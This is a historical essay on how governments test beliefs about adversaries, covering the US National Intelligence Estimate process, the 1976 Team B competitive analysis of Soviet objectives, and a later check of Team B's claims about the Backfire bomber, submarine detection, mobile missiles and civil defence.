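# Testing beliefs about adversaries: Team B, red teams, unofficial dialogue and the claims made about an AI race

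## What does it mean to test a belief about an adversary?

A threat belief concerns what an adversary can do, intends to do, or would do in response to one's own acts. Governments buy weapons, sign treaties and start wars partly because of such beliefs. Testing one means comparing it with evidence or arguments that could show it to be wrong, ideally before anyone acts on it. Since the Second World War, officials and scholars have developed several ways to do this, including rival teams of analysts, appointed critics, forecasts that are scored afterwards, and unofficial talks with experts from the other country. The most disputed test came in 1976, when the US government let panels of outside critics, known as Team B, write their own assessment of the Soviet threat to compete with the official one. People now make similar claims about rivals in artificial intelligence, usually that a competing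 country or company is racing ahead and will not slow down.

### Capability, intention and response

Some beliefs about an adversary concern capability, such as how accurate Soviet missiles were. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable, the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads would land. Accuracy mattered because American missiles sat in hardened underground silos. By the standard rule of thumb, a warhead's power against such a target grows with the two-thirds power of its explosive yield and with the inverse square of its miss distance, so halving the miss distance does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. The question of accuracy has a definite answer, and satellite photographs and intercepted test signals can narrow the range of estimates even when nobody outside Moscow has seen the actual figure.

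The narrowing can take years. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022), a history of American estimates from Johnson to Carter, describes a dispute over the SS-9, a new Soviet missile. Analysts could not tell whether it could carry several warheads that each fly to a separate target. The official 1968 estimate was that it could not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's intelligence agency disagreed, and the dispute continued into the next administration.

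Whether Soviet leaders planned to fight and win a nuclear war is a question about intention, and here the evidence is thinner. An accurate missile is useful both to a government that plans to strike first and to one that only wants to deter an attack. Analysts had to infer the purpose from doctrine, exercises, speeches and spending. Knowing an adversary's capability may settle very little about its intentions. Six days before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the CIA circulated a memorandum in which it judged the North's forces capable of taking Seoul. According to *Estimative Intelligence* (Ford 1993), by a former staff chief of the CIA's estimating office, a few junior analysts wanted the memorandum to include a serious warning of possible invasion, but their superiors limited it to capabilities and left out North Korean intentions.

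Another kind of belief concerns conditional response, such as whether an adversary would stop if we stopped. Pulcini found that by the mid-1960s American policymakers also expected their analysts to judge Soviet "decisions, desires, intentions" and how American moves would affect them. Missile defence was the pressing case. In September 1966 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, received a memo on what a freeze on missile defence would do to the strategic balance. Beliefs about response are the hardest to check, because the evidence that would settle them appears only if one's own side stops. A government convinced that its rival will never stop keeps building, so it never gets that evidence.

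People often assume that an adversary reasons as they would, a habit known as mirror-imaging. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office for some fifteen years, gives an example in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the CIA's collection of his essays. In the early 1960s the official estimate was that the Soviets would probably turn to nuclear weapons if a conventional war proved indecisive. Army Intelligence dissented. Its officers knew that the United States would not use nuclear weapons first, and they estimated that the Soviets would hold back too.

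### Why such beliefs go untested

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of analytic methods, warns that an adversary's intentions and capabilities are hard to understand, especially when the adversary conceals them. Governments also keep secrets from their own analysts, which gets less attention. As Ford points out, American moves are part of the situation an American analyst has to judge, yet the analyst often does not know about the most sensitive ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that departments are reluctant to share their plans with the many people who work on an estimate. This secrecy does the most damage to beliefs about how an adversary will respond, because analysts cannot predict Moscow's reaction to a step that Washington has not told them about.

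Another obstacle is that an official who doubts an alarming belief takes a personal risk that an official who repeats it does not. Underrating a danger leads to casualties and inquiries. The Americans who designed the estimating system had lived through Pearl Harbor and then two surprises in Korea. In October 1950 the CIA told President Truman that full-scale Chinese intervention in Korea was not probable that year; on 25 November some thirty Chinese divisions attacked. Overrating a danger mostly produces surplus weapons, and it is hard to prove them surplus, since they may have deterred the threat that never arrived. Overrating also does harm, though, and occasionally the error becomes public. The Council on Foreign Relations' explainer *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which President Bush cited in making the case for war. A Senate committee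 found two years later that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it.

Interests also shape beliefs about an adversary, and can push them in either direction. When the US Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, Kent recalls, it dissented from any remark in an estimate that the Soviets were unenthusiastic about such a project. The Air Force also expected the Soviet heavy bomber force to grow very considerably at a time when it favoured a large bomber fleet of its own. In 1969 the Nixon administration needed evidence of an imminent threat to get its missile defence programme through Congress. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, testified that the SS-9 carried multiple warheads or soon would, while the CIA's director refused to confirm it.

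Officials can also have an interest in estimates that play down a threat. Robert McNamara, who as Secretary of Defense opposed both a new bomber and a large missile defence, relied on estimates that existing American forces were adequate. During the Vietnam War, the Navy was responsible for stopping supplies from moving south along the coast, and it reported that nothing got through. Large quantities of material kept turning up near the sea, but Naval Intelligence objected to even tentative suggestions that supplies were getting past the blockade. None of this proves that McNamara or the Navy argued in bad faith or reached wrong conclusions. Kent lost patience with many of these dissents, but he still thought that Army officers who defended their service's doctrine mostly believed it, because they had grown up equating a strong Army with the country's safety. Their sincerity is a reason to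 want a test that does not depend on anyone admitting bias.

People excuse dangerous acts, such as building a new weapon or dropping a precaution, by pointing to what a rival will otherwise do. That excuse is weaker if they could have checked their belief about the rival and did not.

### How an estimate is made

In the United States, the main written form of such beliefs is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgement of the intelligence agencies. General Walter Bedell Smith, as Director of Central Intelligence, started the series in the autumn of 1950, amid the intelligence failures over Korea. In Kent's time an estimate began with terms of reference that set out what it should answer. The agencies sent in contributions, staff in the Office of National Estimates wrote a draft, and a board of senior officials reworked it. Representatives of the agencies then went through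 the text paragraph by paragraph, and finally their chiefs approved it at a meeting chaired by the Director. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and one on Soviet forces could take six to eight months. The process was much faster in an emergency. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, one official drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour, and the agency chiefs discussed and cleared it the same night.

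The finished paper was the Director's, and the other agencies could not outvote him. An agency that disagreed could record a dissent, usually in a footnote giving its own view. Kent thought this arrangement indispensable, because negotiating every dispute down to an acceptable compromise would have left "meaningless platitudes", and forcing the text on unwilling agencies would have led to open rebellion.

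The 1969 estimate of Soviet strategic forces showed the limits of recording dissent in footnotes. Its main text held that the Soviets did not intend the SS-9 to carry separately aimed warheads, but the Director, under pressure from the White House, also made his analysts add compromise language, and four agencies added dissents. A member of the White House staff told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the text looked like "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". The estimate showed readers that the experts disagreed but gave them little help in deciding who was right. Kent could remember no case in which one party to a dispute lacked information that the other had. If he was right, sharing more evidence would not have helped, because the disputes were over what the evidence meant.

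William Colby, as Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the Office of National Estimates in 1973 and gave its work to individual National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or subject. Team B challenged their system. A National Intelligence Council took over at the start of 1980 and now sits under the Director of National Intelligence. By law, the Council must include "alternate views" from the agencies whenever it considers them appropriate, so it decides whether to include dissent from its own judgements.

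### The devices

An independent estimate is a second assessment of a question by people who do not answer to those who made the first. Kent saw the value of this even within the official system. When the Pentagon moved in the early 1960s to merge the intelligence work of the three armed services, his office worried about losing the "greatly differing interpretations" that the separate services had supplied.

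Competitive analysis gives two or more teams the same evidence and compares their conclusions. The 1976 Team B exercise was of this type. The idea dated from 1966, when Henry Owen, head of policy planning at the State Department, suggested that a group of inside and outside experts reconsider Soviet intentions, capabilities and reactions before the President decided on missile defence. A White House aide, Spurgeon Keeny, dismissed the proposal as "another Gaither panel", a reference to a 1957 exercise that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength.

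A red team is a group that thinks as the adversary would, or that deliberately attacks a plan or judgement. In AI companies the term usually means something different, probing a model for faults. CIA analysts used the approach during the Vietnam War, when McNamara asked them to study the Vietnamese Communists' will to persist. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they disagree with it. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century to assemble the case against candidates for sainthood (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*). Colby wanted to bring something like it into American intelligence after his analysts failed to foresee the October 1973 war.

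A scored forecast is a probability that one person assigns to an event in advance and another person later grades against what happened. Kent saw the need for numbers in 1951, after his office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He polled the board that had approved the phrase. One member took it to mean odds of about 80 to 20 in favour of an attack, another 20 to 80, and the rest fell somewhere between. The Brier score, a common way to grade such figures, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. No attack came, so the first member would have scored 0.64 and the second 0.04. One event is weak evidence of either member's judgement, and only a long run of forecasts can separate skill from luck.

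Track-two dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, some of whom have access to their governments. Official talks are called track one. Because some of the evidence comes from the adversary's own side, track-two dialogue is attractive for questions about what the adversary intends and how it would respond, but it is also exposed to deception.

### What a good test would do

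Three questions apply to each of these methods. Does it make beliefs more accurate? Could its result either support or contradict the belief being tested? Do decision-makers use the result? The questions resemble the three wishes that Kent imagined for his profession: to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good.

Accuracy is the obvious requirement and the slowest to check, because the truth about a rival may take decades to come out, if it ever does. Changing people's minds doesn't necessarily make their beliefs more accurate. A panel that raises an estimate improves it only if the estimate was too low, and by no more than the original error.

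Whether a test can come out either way depends on how its organisers set it up, so an observer can often judge this long before the facts are in. Kent compared an honest estimate to a pyramid that rises from a base of fact towards a conclusion at the top. He had also seen writers pick the conclusion first and then work downwards, joining it to the facts as neatly as possible. In a milder version, the writer sees that the argument is heading somewhere awkward for his department or his career, and goes back to rearrange the evidence. Either method would have produced much the same verdict whatever the adversary was doing, so the verdict is no guide to the adversary.

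An estimate's accuracy does not determine how policymakers use it. Ford credits the estimates on Indochina with a remarkably good record, but policymakers, who were usually more optimistic, at times pressed the analysts to conform. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was badly wrong, yet it became part of the public case for war. Even a sound challenge can leave readers unsure what to do. In 1974, when Colby's staff sought views on the devil's advocate idea, one intelligence officer asked what anyone should do with the advocate's alternative position besides ask policymakers to worry about it.

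Kent made a modest claim for the influence of estimates. A policymaker who already agrees with an estimate finds it unnecessary, and one who disagrees will attack it. But others at the table, often including the President, are laymen on the subject, and a careful estimate raises the standard that both sides have to meet to persuade them. He warned, however, that once readers catch the estimators shaping a conclusion to suit a policy, the paper loses its credibility with everyone who hears of it, including those who liked the conclusion.

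## What happened in the Team B exercise of 1976?

Colby's reorganisation of 1973 did not end criticism of the estimates on Soviet nuclear forces. The most persistent critics sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of prominent outsiders whose members by 1975 included the physicist Edward Teller and the former Treasury Secretary George Shultz. In April 1974, as Pulcini found, the Board warned that the Soviets saw themselves "as approaching the threshold of overall superiority". The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought the Board had not gone far enough.

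That summer Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND research institute, argued in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that American officials had for years forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets went on to deploy. Anyone with access to satellite photographs could check his claim. General Daniel Graham, the incoming head of the DIA, formally asked the administration to address the estimates' failings. Over the next two years the dispute about missile counts grew into one about what Soviet leaders wanted.

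### From complaint to experiment

Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, helped to start the process. At a lunch in June 1975 he suggested that the Board send President Ford its views on strategic estimates, according to *Talker for Lunch with PFIAB Thursday, August 7, 1975* (Ober, 1975), a briefing note for Kissinger. On 8 August the Board's chairman, retired admiral George W. Anderson Jr., handed Ford a letter proposing a "competitive analysis". Kissinger's support was lukewarm. That morning he had told Ford that the Board was overdoing the matter a bit, though the estimates could be improved, according to the source notes to *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, the State Department's collection of documents on the episode.

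Colby, with the unanimous support of the agency chiefs, answered that the Board should first examine the estimate then in preparation and then decide what it wanted. He persuaded Ford that outside supervision at that stage would be inappropriate. This delayed the Board by about half a year. Three of its members (Teller, the businessman Robert Galvin and John Foster, a former head of Pentagon research) evaluated the 1975 estimate, and the Board concluded that it was weak. In April 1976 the Board proposed the experiment again.

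By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby as Director of Central Intelligence, and Ford was fighting for his party's nomination. Pulcini reads Ford's agreement as a concession to Republican hard-liners. The CIA was also poorly placed to defend its judgement, because in May it published a paper doubling its estimate of Soviet defence spending. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, explained to Ford that the agency had underestimated the spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, so the revision made "no difference in their force strength".

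The CIA, though, helped to set up the exercise. George Carver, who supervised the National Intelligence Officers, visited Galvin in Chicago on 12 May. Two weeks later he drafted the letter setting out the Board's ground rules for the agency, and asked Bush for permission to send Galvin "the PFIAB Treaty". Bush wrote on the note, "let her fly!! OK". The Board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, then signed the ground rules and sent them to Bush.

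By June the two sides had settled the terms. Outside experts would study the data available to the government's analysts and write their own papers. Bush's representatives would make the arrangements and monitor the work, and members of the Board would help choose the experts. Team A was a label for the people already drafting that year's National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces, NIE 11-3/8. Their paper covered far more than the disputed questions, and they disagreed among themselves. More of them came from the Defense Department than from either the CIA or the State Department.

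### The three panels

Team B consisted of three panels. Two worked on technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles and low-altitude air defence, and the third worked on Soviet objectives. The three panels met on 9 September to compare notes. The agency released the minutes in a collection of papers that takes its title from the earliest, CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

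Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy panel, said that the Soviets had designed their newest missiles to be highly accurate, but that their actual accuracy depended on the guidance instruments. His group believed that the instruments were better than the estimate allowed, though he admitted that they had no data on the guidance systems of the two newest heavy missiles. They relied on indirect evidence, such as the Soviet habit of testing missiles from operational silos, which the United States did not do. Herbst added that American experience with the Minuteman missile had shown that a guidance system can turn out better or worse than its designers expect.

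On the air defence panel, Jim Drake thought the Soviets could probably cut an attacking bomber force to about 10 to 15 per cent of its original size. He conceded that Soviet exercises put less emphasis on low-altitude defence than he expected, but his colleague Charles Lerch replied that such exercises were becoming more frequent. Both men said they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

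People usually use "Team B" to mean the panel on Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. His associates were the political scientist William Van Cleave, Graham (by then retired), Thomas Wolfe of RAND and the retired Air Force general John Vogt. Five advisers joined them, among them Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The panel explained in the introduction to its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA later declassified, that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat".

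Team B's mandate also favored a more alarming view of Soviet aims. Its members were to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the intelligence estimates stated, and if so, to explain what had gone wrong. Nobody asked them whether an equally good case could be made that Soviet aims were more modest.

At the first meeting, on 18 August, Pipes remarked that the Board had given the panel no fixed definition of its mandate, "and perhaps that's just as well". The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Nobody ordered the documents for the panel's small library until after this meeting. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the panel, later denied that Pipes had written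 about Soviet intentions before looking at the data. That may well be true, but the members had agreed on the main faults of the estimate before the panel began its own study.

The panel argued about how the Soviets meant to profit from military superiority, but nobody on it doubted that they were after it. On 8 September Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt disagreed. He thought that they would rather avoid war, and that they wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of its allies. When Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets might be hiding a capability to fire missiles on a low, fast path, General Jasper Welch, an Air Force adviser to the panel, objected that they had little to gain by hiding it.

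The panel had twelve weeks, and most members could work only a day or two a week. In September outside experts briefed them, including Sherman Kent, the retired head of the office whose work they were criticising. Pipes was to write a draft by the end of the month and perhaps send it for comment to Wohlstetter, Teller and Foster, who had all helped to bring the exercise about. In the finished report the members admitted that the time "clearly was insufficient" and that the report had flaws as a result.

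### What the objectives panel argued

The panel began by arguing that intentions are difficult to infer from what analysts call hard data, mainly satellite photographs and intercepted signals. It charged that the estimators had relied on American ideas instead. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so nuclear forces made sense to them only as a deterrent. In the panel's view, the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders agreed, and so interpreted Soviet missiles as insurance against an American attack. The panel called this mirror-imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the misunderstanding.

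The panel thought soft data could have corrected the error. The term covers evidence open to interpretation, such as military journals, speeches to party members, and the history and habits of the Soviet system. From this material the panel concluded that Soviet strategists saw a force able to win a war as the best way to deter one, and that they treated nuclear weapons as one part of a "grand strategy" that included diplomacy, propaganda and conventional armies. If Soviet nuclear strength made American threats to retaliate unconvincing, Moscow could use its large conventional forces to greater effect without firing a missile.

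Ten papers then applied this argument to particular programmes, including civil defence, bunkers for commanders, mobile missiles and the new Backfire bomber. Under the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each side is safe because each can destroy the other's society after absorbing a first strike. In the case of civil defence, a government that accepted this doctrine would have little use for shelters, but one that expected to survive a nuclear war and come out ahead would want them. The estimators had judged each programme separately and found none decisive. The panel considered them together and concluded that the Soviet leadership ultimately sought global hegemony and probably believed that nuclear war "could be fought and won". It warned of a possible short-term threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983".

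Generals everywhere write about winning because that is their job, and Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, his defence of the exercise ten years later, granted that mere assertions of this kind could be dismissed as "pap for the generals". But he held that Soviet strategists had also given a reason. They argued that missiles allowed a country to decide a war at once with a pre-emptive strike, instead of having to accumulate victories in battle. Pipes blamed the American mistake on scientists who had become influential in Washington after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957. He wrote that they treated deterrence like a law of physics, so it did not occur to them that people with a different history might reason differently about the same weapons.

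This is a serious argument against assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, but it is less good at establishing what they did think. The panel rejected the idea that Soviet programmes were mainly a reaction to American ones, seeing it as another case of mirror-imaging. But the panel had chosen to leave American forces out of its report except to give perspective, so it could not properly compare the two sides' moves.

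### The confrontations and the leak

Once the panels had first drafts, the two sides met formally three times in the autumn. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later examined the documents and interviewed people from both teams. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), it found "a mutual give-and-take" on the technical questions and judged that those panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. It found little give-and-take on Soviet objectives, where the agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders. Pipes remembered that meeting as a "disaster" for Team A, which was "badly mauled", as quoted on the conservative blog Power Line. Seniority and practice in debate would have given Pipes's side an advantage whatever the Soviets intended.

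The CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the objectives panel's report 1 December and the official estimate 21 December. On 2 December several panel members met to discuss publicity. The CIA had refused to declassify the report. Pipes said he would urge the Board to make it available to as large an audience as possible, and if that failed, the members could publish articles that avoided classified information. Nitze suggested papers at a lower classification, which more officials could read. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort the report and be used to discredit the panel.

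Details of the exercise leaked, some of them while it was still going on, although Bush and Cherne had both ordered the participants to keep quiet. On 26 December the *New York Times* ran a story on the sombre new assessments of Soviet strategy. The Senate committee could not determine who was responsible, and it complained that the details had reached the public in "garbled and one-sided form". The panel wanted a wide readership, but that does not prove its members were the source.

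The *Times* story also included the claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee called this incorrect. The estimates had begun to change before the panel met. Pulcini notes that the 1975 estimate already included an assessment of Soviet intentions and gave more room to dissent. The panel itself acknowledged that the estimates of the previous two years had taken "a more realistic view" of the Soviet build-up. Wallop, a critic of the estimates, complained in 1978 that they still said only that the Soviets might be seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, and could not be sure it would work. *Reagan's Dr. Strange Love*, a 1981 profile of Pipes in Washington Monthly, still said that his team had "totally revised CIA estimates of Soviet strength".

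### What the Senate and the CIA concluded

The Senate committee published a summary of its classified study in February 1978. It assessed how well the exercise had worked, without trying to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can rate an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. The committee thought it was legitimate to ask outside experts to review the estimates, and that the estimates would have benefited from such review earlier. But it found that the outcome on Soviet objectives was "predetermined" because the organisers had drawn the panel from one segment of opinion. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to explain past errors naturally consisted of people who had disagreed with them.

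The committee held the Board and Bush's office responsible for the one-sided membership, and described the monitoring of the objectives panel as fairly loose. It said that the intelligence agencies had weakened the exercise by sending junior staff, and that the organisers had wrongly portrayed the agencies as "doves" when their analysts held a wide range of views. The committee also criticised both papers for concentrating on military hardware, and thought the estimate's passage on Soviet objectives was too short to be useful.

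It also criticised Pipes's panel for spending much of its effort on old estimates, when the Board and Bush had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The panel had a reason to study old estimates, since an error of method may become visible only over many years. Pipes also told his colleagues on 8 September that Galvin, who had helped to write the experiment's terms and whose subcommittee was in charge of it, had approved a report that would both reinterpret the data and criticise the estimating process.

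Senator Gary Hart went much further in a separate statement, calling the competitive analysis "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. The Board's correspondence had convinced him that its members called the estimates deficient because they disliked the conclusions. He did not accept that the exercise had encouraged dissent, because every agency could already dissent. He thought hand-picked advocates of the worst case had intimidated people with more balanced opinions. The one-way mandate supports Hart's account of what the Board wanted. His claim that the exercise compromised the objectivity of the official estimate is harder to defend, because the committee found no reversal and the analysts had been revising their views for several years.

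A year earlier, in February 1977, the staff who served the Director across all the intelligence agencies had drafted a response after reviewing the estimates back to 1960. It has since been released as CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). The staff wrote that the panel's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". They thought the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet objectives was far too simplistic.

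The staff nevertheless upheld much of the criticism. They agreed that the estimators had engaged in mirror-imaging by believing that Soviet leaders would be content with rough parity in missiles. Soft data available at the time, when reread later, indicated that Moscow had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. The agencies had neglected such material in the late 1960s and were slow to recover because they had lost skilled people. The staff also accepted that the estimates often compared American and Soviet strength without supporting analysis. In several recent estimates, they found reasonable support for about half of these comparisons.

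The staff sided with the estimators on two points. The panel saw mirror-imaging in the official view of Soviet anti-submarine warfare and beam weapons, but the staff found that analysts had openly discussed the differences between Soviet and American approaches and had reached a different conclusion from the evidence. The staff also doubted the panel's suggestion that estimators had played down the Soviet build-up to suit détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. They argued that the low missile forecasts of the late 1960s came from a short-sighted focus on the programmes then visible. Because the staff were judging their own institutions, their defence of the estimators deserves some caution, and their admissions are more persuasive.

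### What influence it had

Within government, the exercise changed analysts' working habits more than their conclusions. According to the staff's draft, the Director had just required estimators to label any judgement that rested on a comparison of American and Soviet forces and to give its basis. Rumsfeld praised the panel's insights into method, and in January 1977 the National Security Council discussed the shortcomings of the estimates. Pulcini found that the agencies also considered a new method that would use soft data and address Soviet grand strategy. An internal CIA comment on the staff's draft called for a task group on Soviet objectives that would include outside scholars, because interest in the Team B affair had created a demand for such work.

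Analysts from different agencies also came to agree that the Soviets had "never accepted the concept of mutual assured destruction", in the words of a paper the State Department has published. That was close to Team B's central claim. It is hard to say how much the panel influenced them, because analysts were already paying more attention to Soviet doctrine in the early 1970s.

The panel's own proposals were less successful. In *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues asked the Board for a new outside team perhaps every second year, with different members each time and reports that would go straight to the President. They also wanted estimators to set out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence side by side, with the arguments for and against each. This was a sound rule, but their own report was written as a lawyer's brief and was not designed to follow it. President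 Carter abolished the Board in 1977, which removed the sponsor of any second exercise. The Senate committee recommended further outside reviews by broader panels, but Pulcini judges that its criticism of the 1976 exercise ended any attempt to repeat it.

Team B's ideas lasted longer in public debate. In 1977 Pipes wrote a paper entitled "What Is the Soviet Union Up To?" for the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for a stronger defence. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he recalled that its main theme was that Moscow sought global hegemony through a grand strategy. Moynihan observed in 1978 that the idea of a Soviet drive for strategic superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". He cited Carter's Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, who had written that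 nobody could assume the Soviet effort came from "pure deterrence". Hart attributed this change partly to a campaign of leaks meant to justify new weapons. The continuing Soviet build-up, which Brown was describing, would have pushed opinion the same way even without Team B.

When Ronald Reagan became President in 1981, Pipes joined the National Security Council staff as its senior adviser on Soviet and East European affairs. The following year Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, said that a defence secretary who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved impeachment. Pipes later cited this remark as a sign that Washington had abandoned mutual assured destruction, and traced the change back to Team B. He was crediting his own work, but the panel's argument had plainly reached the people who ran American defence policy. The argument still has advocates. NIPP's *From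 the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, reprinted parts of the panel's report with an introduction arguing that some of the faults the report described "still continue to permeate U.S. assessments of its adversaries".

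## How accurate were Team B and the estimates it attacked?

Senator Wallop objected to the Senate review on the grounds that nobody can rate an estimate without asking whether it is true. That question was hard to answer in 1978 because most of the disputed claims concerned Soviet secrets or events up to ten years away. Those years have passed and some of the secrets are now known, so it is possible to check whether each team was right.

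Garthoff gives the fullest assessment of Team B's claims in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter the CIA published about its own record. He concluded that nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimates had proved wrong, and that on several important points it had "corrected" figures to show more danger. Garthoff was hardly a neutral judge, since he had been arguing in print against the alarmed view of Soviet intentions since 1978. Checking the individual claims supports most of his verdict, though the panel did better on a few of them than he allows.

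### The Backfire bomber

American agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire bomber threatened the United States or only Europe, China and the surrounding seas. The official estimators thought the Soviets wanted it mainly for targets near their borders. Most agencies put its radius without refuelling at about 2,800 miles, while CIA analysts had recently cut the figure to between 1,850 and 2,100 nautical miles.

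Team B thought this argument about range was largely academic. In a report the CIA later declassified, its members pointed out that every Backfire the Americans had seen carried a refuelling probe. Two refuellings would give even the weakest version a radius of more than 3,000 nautical miles. The panel expected the Soviets to have built "perhaps 500" Backfires by early 1984. The Soviets were also producing the Fencer, a smaller aircraft well suited to attacking NATO, and the panel thought the two fleets together would be larger than targets in Europe and Asia alone required.

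The Soviets acquired 235 Backfires by 1984, less than half the panel's figure, and based them for missions around the Soviet periphery, as the CIA had expected. Garthoff adds that the panel considerably overestimated the aircraft's range. The panel did list the evidence against its own view, noting that the Soviets had few tankers, practised refuelling very little, flew short training missions and did not send the bombers to forward bases in the Arctic. But it gave all of this less weight than what the aircraft could do if the Soviets chose. American estimators had made a similar mistake in 1954. They expected the Soviets to have 850 tankers by 1959 so that their medium bombers could reach America, but the Soviets never acquired more than about 70.

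The argument that 500 bombers were too many for Europe and Asia also resembled earlier mistakes. In the mid-1950s the estimators expected the Soviet force of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. They underestimated medium-range missiles too, forecasting a "requirement" for 250 launchers when the Soviets went on to deploy 709. In both cases American analysts, who worried most about attacks on America, could not see why the Soviets wanted so many weapons for targets nearer the Soviet Union.

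Garthoff calls this a case of mirror-imaging that critics of mirror-imaging have failed to recognise. He is unfair to Team B. One of its ten papers criticised the estimators for putting these shorter-range forces in separate documents because the Pentagon sorted its own forces that way, and called this "unabashed mirror-imaging". It also noted that the 1964 estimate had forecast a sharp fall in medium bombers that never happened. This was right, but other Team B members' argument about the Backfire assumed that the Soviets could have only a modest use for such bombers.

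### Submarines, mobile missiles and shelters

American missile submarines were the nuclear forces the Soviets had the least hope of destroying, because they could not find them in the open ocean. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets "little potential" for solving this problem within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets were spending heavily on detection methods that did not rely on sound, such as magnetic sensors and the study of submarine wakes. American intelligence had found no working system, which Team B found "difficult to understand" given the size of the effort. Team B suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems.

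This reasoning treated a lack of evidence as a reason for alarm. American analysts might have missed such a system if the Soviets had built one, but they would certainly have found nothing if the Soviets had not. Finding nothing was therefore more likely if no system existed, and it should have made the panel somewhat less worried. The panel had a better argument available, which was that American scientists understood the technology too poorly to recognise a Soviet success. That would be a reason to treat finding nothing as weak evidence and to doubt a firm ten-year forecast, but not a reason to think that a system existed. The panel also sensibly asked for a full review by scientists with no stake in the outcome. The detection threat never materialised, and the official forecast held up.

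The record on mobile missiles is more mixed. The SS-20 was a medium-range missile that used the first two stages of the SS-16, an intercontinental missile that could be launched from a vehicle. Team B feared that the Soviets would hide stocks of third stages and, in a crisis, quickly convert SS-20s into SS-16s. It also expected the SS-16 programme to "continue apace", while the estimators thought it would stay small. The Soviets never deployed the SS-16 and never converted an SS-20, and Garthoff counts both points against Team B.

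Soviet documents complicate that score. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990, to show that in the mid-1970s the Soviets planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s by 1985. They later judged the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up in the SALT II arms control talks. Team B was therefore more accurate about the Soviet plan, but the estimators came closer to the outcome. The estimators had also written that the Soviets would probably give up the mobile version if the two countries reached a SALT II agreement.

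On missile defence, the panel wrote that the scale of Soviet work on lasers and particle beams was "difficult to overestimate", but Garthoff says the panel did overestimate it. He also says that it predicted a mobile missile defence system, which never appeared. The panel had written, more cautiously, that mobile components combined with existing anti-aircraft missiles could produce a significant defence.

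Civil defence was a test of Team B's claim that the Soviets were preparing to survive a nuclear war. The summaries of the official estimates did not mention it between 1966 and 1974, and the 1974 summary had one sentence on it, which held that it could not "prevent massive casualties and the breakdown of the economic structure". Team B complained that no serious study supported this conclusion. It cited photographs of new shelters, emigrants' reports of evacuation drills, and spending equivalent to about a billion dollars a year. It concluded from a Soviet manual and other sources that the Soviets aimed to keep deaths below 10 million, and it saw no reason why they should fail if they kept up the effort.

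Soviet leaders had heard a very different figure. According to a general who was present at a 1972 exercise, officers told them that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industrial capacity. The shelter programme later expanded, so the briefing does not establish what the programme could have achieved by 1980. But Garthoff describes the effort as large and ineffective, and in 1981 Soviet military planners still expected a nuclear war to be a catastrophe. The estimators reached the better conclusion, although the panel was right that they had done little to support it.

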